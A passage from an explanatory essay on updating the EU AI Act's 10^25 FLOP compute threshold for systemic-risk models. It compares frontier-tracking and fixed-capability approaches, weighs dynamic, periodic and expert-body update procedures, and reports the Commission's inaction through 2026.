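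California's procedure is slower because the Department of Technology can only recommend a change. The vetoed SB 1047 would have let a state agency make one. A bill passed by the legislature in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028.

US federal agencies usually have to publish a proposal, invite comments and explain their final rule. Congress exempted export controls from most of these steps, so BIS could issue its limit of 12 million TPP as an interim final rule and take comments afterwards. The exemption also makes BIS's rules less dependable. Exporters had prepared for the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, for example, before BIS abandoned it. A president can remove a threshold set by executive order even faster. In January 2025, a new president revoked an October 2023 order that had set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

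### Should the threshold rise or fall?

How the 10²⁵ threshold should be updated depends on its purpose. According to Erben and colleagues, the training compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. A threshold meant to catch the most advanced models would have to rise at that rate. But better methods also reduce the compute needed for a given capability, by about a factor of three a year according to the more cautious estimates. If the threshold is meant to catch every model above a fixed level of capability, it would have to fall by that factor each year.

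| Years after setting the threshold | Tracking the largest models (4 to 5 times a year) | Tracking a fixed capability (3 times a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 1 | 4 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 2 | 1.6 × 10²⁶ to 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 3 | 6.4 × 10²⁶ to 1.25 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP |

After three years, one threshold has risen 64- to 125-fold and the other has fallen 27-fold, so no compromise number could serve both aims for long.

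Erben and colleagues share the first aim and would use compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, because a regulator can assess only a limited number and unfamiliar dangers are most likely to appear in the newest ones. The European Commission reads the Act similarly and expects the level of "high-impact capabilities" to change as models improve.

The second aim appeals to people who worry about what a model can do, regardless of what other models are available. A model that can plan a cyberattack doesn't become less useful to an attacker when a better model appears. Heim and Koessler accept that improving efficiency is a reason to lower a threshold over time, but they also list reasons to raise it. Regulators may learn that models just above the threshold are harmless, and cheaper computing brings smaller companies over the threshold, which can less easily afford to comply. Changes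 in society could be a reason to raise or lower it, depending on whether defences improve faster than the number of capable attackers grows.

The Act doesn't settle the matter. Recital 111, in the version on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples of reasons to adjust the threshold. Better algorithms suggest lowering it because each operation yields more capability, while more efficient hardware suggests raising it because each euro buys more operations and so more models exceed the threshold. Under Article 51(3), the thresholds should "reflect the state of the art", which fits the first aim better.

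If the threshold tracks the largest models, it would rise to 6.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP after three years, and the presumption would not apply to a model just below that. Such a model would have been trained with about 64 times the compute of the models the threshold was written to catch, using methods 27 times as efficient, so its effective compute would be about 1,700 times theirs. People who want the threshold to mark a fixed capability level can reasonably ask why this model should get less attention than a far weaker one did three years earlier.

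If the threshold tracked a fixed capability, it would fall to 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP in the same period. That is below the 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP of Model H in the Commission's annex, which has only a billion parameters and surely can't match the best models of 2023. At the sixfold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues estimate, the threshold would be 4.6 × 10²² FLOP, less than half the level at which the Commission treats a model as general-purpose. Thousands of weak models would then be presumed dangerous because a few efficient developers could do much more with the same compute.

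This second consequence seems worse for a threshold meant as a first filter. As old capabilities come to require less compute, Erben and colleagues would rely on other regulatory tools and lower the threshold only as a last resort, because a lower threshold would also cover many outdated models.

The study identifies two developments that would undermine its approach. Efficiency might begin to improve faster than compute grows, and several estimates suggest this has already happened. Or developers might keep their base models and add capability through post-training that uses little compute, in which case compute thresholds would stop working altogether. The study found no sign of this second development in early 2025. But GPT-5, released that August, probably took less training compute than its weaker predecessor GPT-4.5, so the yearly growth rates in the table may not hold either.

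### Three ways to keep a threshold current

Once a regulator has settled on tracking the frontier, it needs a procedure. Erben and colleagues compare three.

A dynamic threshold would follow a formula, for example a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. It would adjust immediately and without meetings, but it would depend on what companies disclose. If the largest known run is 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold is 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If a company then announces a run of 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the threshold rises to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and models between the old and new thresholds are no longer covered. A company could time such an announcement to its own advantage, or withhold it so that its rivals remain subject to the duties. Using the trend across many large runs would reduce the influence of any single one. The formula would also ignore gains in efficiency.

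Erben and colleagues rightly add that a moving threshold makes planning difficult, but the damage would be limited as long as the threshold only rises. Training takes two to six months, during which a threshold that grew four- to fivefold a year would rise by 26% to 124%. A developer might prepare for duties that no longer apply when the model is ready, but the change wouldn't impose duties it hadn't expected.

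Under periodic review, the regulator would reconsider the number once or twice a year after consulting companies and experts. This gives the regulator time to consider its own workload and evidence about risk. Companies can plan for a scheduled decision, but they can also delay a release until after an expected increase. If a technical breakthrough came just after a review, the regulator could not respond until the next one unless the rules allowed an emergency change. Each new value also has to last until the next review. With reviews every six months, the study would set the value high enough to allow for a doubling of compute, so it would be about double what it should be on the first day.

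The third procedure has a permanent expert body continuously monitor the threshold and change it when necessary. Its staff could react quickly and would build up knowledge that a committee that meets occasionally wouldn't have. But it would be expensive, would need safeguards to keep its decisions transparent, and could change a company's duties with little warning. It would also depend on the companies for much of its information, so strategic disclosure would remain a problem.

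The study's recommendation isn't entirely consistent. Its main text tentatively favours continuous assessment, while its executive summary recommends reviews twice a year and an immediate increase in the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP, on the grounds that 10²⁵ would cover too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. The difference may be mostly one of emphasis, since the summary includes ongoing assessment in the reviews. The study also suggests that regulators publish non-binding projections of future thresholds to soften the effect on companies.

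EU law also limits how much the choice matters. Even if an expert body watches the market closely, a delegated act must wait three to six months for Parliament and the Council. At the old growth rate, the compute used in the largest runs would increase by another 40 to 120% before the new threshold took effect. A single delegated act containing a formula would avoid the delay, but it is unclear whether the power to amend a threshold includes the power to replace it with one that updates automatically.

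### Where the 10²⁵ threshold stands

*EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges* (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025) reported in January 2025 that France wanted a new threshold by 2 August 2025, when the duties began to apply. No new threshold was in place by that date. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that Germany had by then joined France in asking for a higher threshold, to reduce the burden on their own companies. The study's concern with regulatory capacity is a different motive for the same change. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported a revision, along with a mechanism for rebuttal. The Commission planned to brief member states in September 2025 and wanted to keep the matter separate from its wider effort to simplify digital rules.

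The Commission has since moved slowly. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note listed a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026. The note gave low priority to the criteria for systemic risk, so the benchmarks meant to supplement the threshold may take even longer. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reports that experts and governments had urged an update but that the Commission hadn't committed to one.

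The EU's first amendment to the AI Act, in July 2026, postponed many duties for high-risk systems but left those for general-purpose models in place, as Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* explains. The Commission appears not to have adopted a delegated act on the threshold by early October 2026, so 10²⁵ FLOP still applies.

It is debatable whether the Commission is free to leave it there. The Act says that the Commission "shall adopt" delegated acts "when necessary", which the law firm Pinsent Masons read as a statutory duty, but the Commission's guidelines describe it as a power. A member state could in principle take the Commission to court for failing to act, but it would have to show that an update was necessary, and that depends on which of the two aims is applied.

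The number of models affected is also unclear. Epoch AI's data showed more than 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP in June 2025. Erben and colleagues used that data to forecast the number at three dates up to August 2026, and their uncertainty ranges ran from 25 to 2,007 models. In an April 2026 article, Bertuzzi expected "tens of models" to pass the threshold in the following months. The AI Office could probably examine 30 models in some depth, but it couldn't do so for 2,000.

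A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would match the number in California and New York, although the states count different operations. If training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, this tenfold increase would make up for only about a year and a half of growth, and the current threshold dates from 2023. By the end of 2026, a threshold that had kept pace would be at least six times the study's proposal.

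Without a new threshold, providers of models that have fallen behind the most advanced ones can only contest the presumption one by one. The Act allows this "exceptionally", so the procedure is poorly suited to handling many qualifying models, and each case requires its own evidence and decision. The problem will become more visible in August 2027, when the transition period ends for models released before August 2025. Meta, for example, will then have to meet the full duties for Llama 3.1 405B, which it released in July 2024 and trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.
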